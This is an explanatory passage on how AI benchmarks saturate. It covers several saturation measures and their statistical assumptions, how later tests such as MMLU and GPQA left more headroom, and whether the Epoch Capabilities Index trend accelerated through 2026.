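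Kiela's chart covers only popular tests. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers a much wider sample of 3,765 vision and language benchmarks from Papers With Code, a website that collected published results. Only 1,935 of them (51%) had results from three or more dates, and the rest had too few to show a trend.

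Ott's team kept only records with at least five entries over at least a year. This left 654 benchmarks, which had 1,079 curves because some benchmarks use several metrics. The team then used a neural network to group the curves by shape.

| Pattern | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| early gains, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| little change, then a leap | 241 | 22% |

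GLUE resembles the second pattern and the Winograd puzzles the third, so neither history is unusual. But a curve can flatten because scores have reached the test's ceiling, methods have stopped improving, or researchers have lost interest. Ott and colleagues could not check the causes for thousands of curves, so the 35% is an upper limit on the share of benchmarks that reached their ceiling early.

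Ott and colleagues measured each new record as a share of the total rise from a test's first result to its best. On this measure, BERT's 7.7-point gain over GPT is 36% of GLUE's rise from 70.0 to 91.3. Across language tasks, gains were modest until 2018, and large ones clustered slightly around 2018 and 2019. Ott and colleagues tentatively interpret this as a jump in language ability. But researchers also created many new tests in those years, and first improvements on a new test are often large, which may explain some of the cluster.

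### Tests in current use

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks that developers of large language models report. It calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are near the highest level the test seems to allow. This definition does not use the human baseline, since a test can still separate models that have all passed that baseline.

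Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in their scores. For scores s₁ and s₅, written as fractions, on a test of n questions:

- SE(s)² = s(1 − s) ÷ √n
- R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)
- index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar's team call an index of 0.7 or more high saturation. Of the 60 tests, 29 were highly saturated, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

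The count of 29 depends heavily on the use of √n, where n is the number of questions. The team used the square root to keep a few enormous tests from dominating. If the first model scores 90% and the fifth 88% on 10,000 questions, the index is 0.82, which counts as highly saturated. With n in place of √n, as in the usual formula for a standard error, the gap is 4.5 standard errors wide and the index is practically zero. When the team made this change across all 60 tests, the ranking stayed similar (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the tests stayed in the same one of five categories. The ranking therefore depends much less on this choice than the count does.

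The index also doesn't show whether a test is near its ceiling, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. A test on which five models were all stuck at 30% would also count as saturated, though Akhtar and colleagues prefer to call this stagnation.

Age made little difference to whether a test was saturated. Of the tests released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. Age may matter more than this suggests, because the sample probably left out older tests that developers had already dropped. Most tests were included only if they appeared in at least five developers' reports from 2022 to 2025.

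Larger test sets were less saturated, but part of this result comes from the formula, since more questions shrink the uncertainty. Keeping the test answers private made no visible difference, though only four of the 60 tests had private answers.

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) uses a simpler rule, counting a benchmark as saturated once any model scores 80%. Of 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reported, 27 were saturated. Of the other 25, fifteen dated from 2025, eight from 2024 and two from earlier. Deveci and Ataman conclude that nearly all the benchmarks released before 2025 were saturated. Their figures show a smaller share, because ten of the unsaturated benchmarks were also released before 2025. Even if all 27 saturated benchmarks predate 2025, the share is 27 of 37, or 73%.

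A fixed threshold also doesn't account for a test's ceiling. By this rule, GLUE saturated in October 2018, when BERT scored 80.5. That was 6.6 points below the human annotators and almost 11 below the best score as of January 2022.

### Why later tests have more headroom

After GLUE and SuperGLUE, researchers built tests on which the models of the day scored much lower. MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in September 2020, has almost 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from law to physics. GPQA, from November 2023, contains science questions that are hard even for people with doctorates in other fields. Its "Diamond" subset has the 198 best-checked questions.

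| Test | Released | Best score at release | Human score | Human score passed after | Points of the gap closed per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | June 2016 | 51.0 | 86.8 | 17 months | 2.1 |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 70.0 | 87.1 | 14 months | 1.2 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8 | 20 months | 0.9 |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9 | 89.8 | 39 months | 1.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | about 39 | about 70 | 10 months | about 3 |

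(The human scores for MMLU and GPQA are estimates for experts.)

Systems took almost three times as long to match people on MMLU as on GLUE because they started 46 points behind instead of 17. They closed both gaps at the same rate in points. Teams fine-tuned their models on GLUE's labelled examples, but tested most models on MMLU with a prompt that contained a few solved examples or none. Contextual AI's post gives this difference as one reason why the curves of later tests are slightly less steep.

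MMLU's crossing date is also debatable. Google's Gemini Ultra scored 90.0 in December 2023 by generating 32 answers to each question and taking the majority answer when enough of them agreed. Without that procedure it scored 83.7.

Models can pass human experts on a benchmark before they saturate it, as happened on GPQA. OpenAI's o1 models passed the experts in September 2024, when models could still gain about 20 points on the test. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic's models had reached 94% by June 2026, 31 months after the test's release, and that Anthropic considered it saturated. On GLUE, the human score was only about four points below the best score ever recorded, so models passed it and saturated the test at nearly the same time.

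Forecasting where scores on a test will level off is difficult. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted straight lines and two kinds of S-curve to the best scores on five tests. S-curves fitted MMLU and GPQA Diamond best, with estimated ceilings of 94% and 92%. Anthropic's 94% on GPQA exceeded that ceiling within two months of the paper's release in April 2026. For HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, the fitted ceiling was 104%, which is impossible. Straight lines fitted two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH, best, but those cannot continue past 100% either. Each fit used only seven to ten scores, too few to establish a ceiling.

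A test with too much headroom can't separate a weak model from a moderately good one, because both score near zero. Kiela's team proposed updating the test continually instead. On their Dynabench platform, people write examples meant to fool a current model, other people check the answers, and developers use the verified examples to test and train the next model. Writing such examples becomes more expensive as models improve. In the later rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, crowdworkers fooled the model in fewer than one attempt in ten. The scores also have the weakness Bowman described, since they partly reflect the mistakes of whichever model the writers were trying to fool.

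Akhtar's team found less saturation among expert-written tests than among crowdsourced ones of similar age. They recommend larger tests, regular updates and a plan for retiring a test once it no longer distinguishes between models.

### A scale without a single ceiling

A different approach is to join many tests into one scale, so that harder ones take over as easier ones saturate. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. It gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts the score as

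score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. WinoGrande, the larger successor to the Winograd puzzles, sets the scale with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so their predicted WinoGrande scores are 83% and 93%. On an imaginary harder test with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3, the predictions are 6% and 61%. The same difference in capability therefore produces a gap of 10 points on WinoGrande and 55 points on the harder test.

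The method can compare an old and a new model even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, by linking them through intermediate models that share benchmarks with each. The team fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with fewer than four scores. The fit doesn't use dates, so a steady rise over time comes from the scores themselves.

The main assumption, that one number can describe a model's ability, holds only roughly. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Krakauer found that a single factor explained 92% of the variation in four tests among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward. The later sample is tiny, but if models are becoming more specialised, any single scale will become less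 informative.

A combined scale with no maximum still needs hard tests to score the strongest models precisely. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's use of the index, reports that most benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, which made its score less certain. Ho, Denain and colleagues also suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have yet scored well on them.

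High scores on it don't necessarily carry over to ordinary work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for an employee.

The index can't show what happened in 2018 because Epoch AI has extended it back only to December 2021. Epoch AI also considers the estimates from before 2023 highly uncertain.

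### Has the index's trend bent?

The trend steepened in 2024. The published index uses an arbitrary scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI later fitted lines to the record-setting models and found that reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for the earlier kind of model. The line for reasoning models also started 4.7 points higher, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate.

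The estimated date of the acceleration depends on the method. Epoch AI's estimate of April 2024 falls before the first reasoning models came out, while progress on METR's Time Horizon, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, sped up by 40% in October 2024. The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI notes that the measures on which progress sped up lean towards programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked automatically and developers can train models on the results. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools.

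Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a highest score of 174, which Claude Fable 5.2 reached on its release on 9 November 2026. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Extending the pre-2024 trend for the older kind of model to that date gives about 146, which puts Fable 5.2 more than four years ahead. Extending the trend for reasoning models gives 168, which puts it about five months ahead.

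It is unclear whether the trend has changed slope a second time. Epoch AI's 90% range for a new record in early November ran from about 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2's score is at the upper edge of that range. Part of the autumn's rise made up for a pause. In the data of 1 September, no model had beaten Claude Fable 5's June score of 162.5, while the trend line had reached 165.

Bogaart and colleagues call the new score "just one data point". Under AI Impacts' rule, one surprising result is not enough to start a new trend, but GPT-6.2 Astra, which shares the top of the index with Fable 5.2, may count as a second such result.
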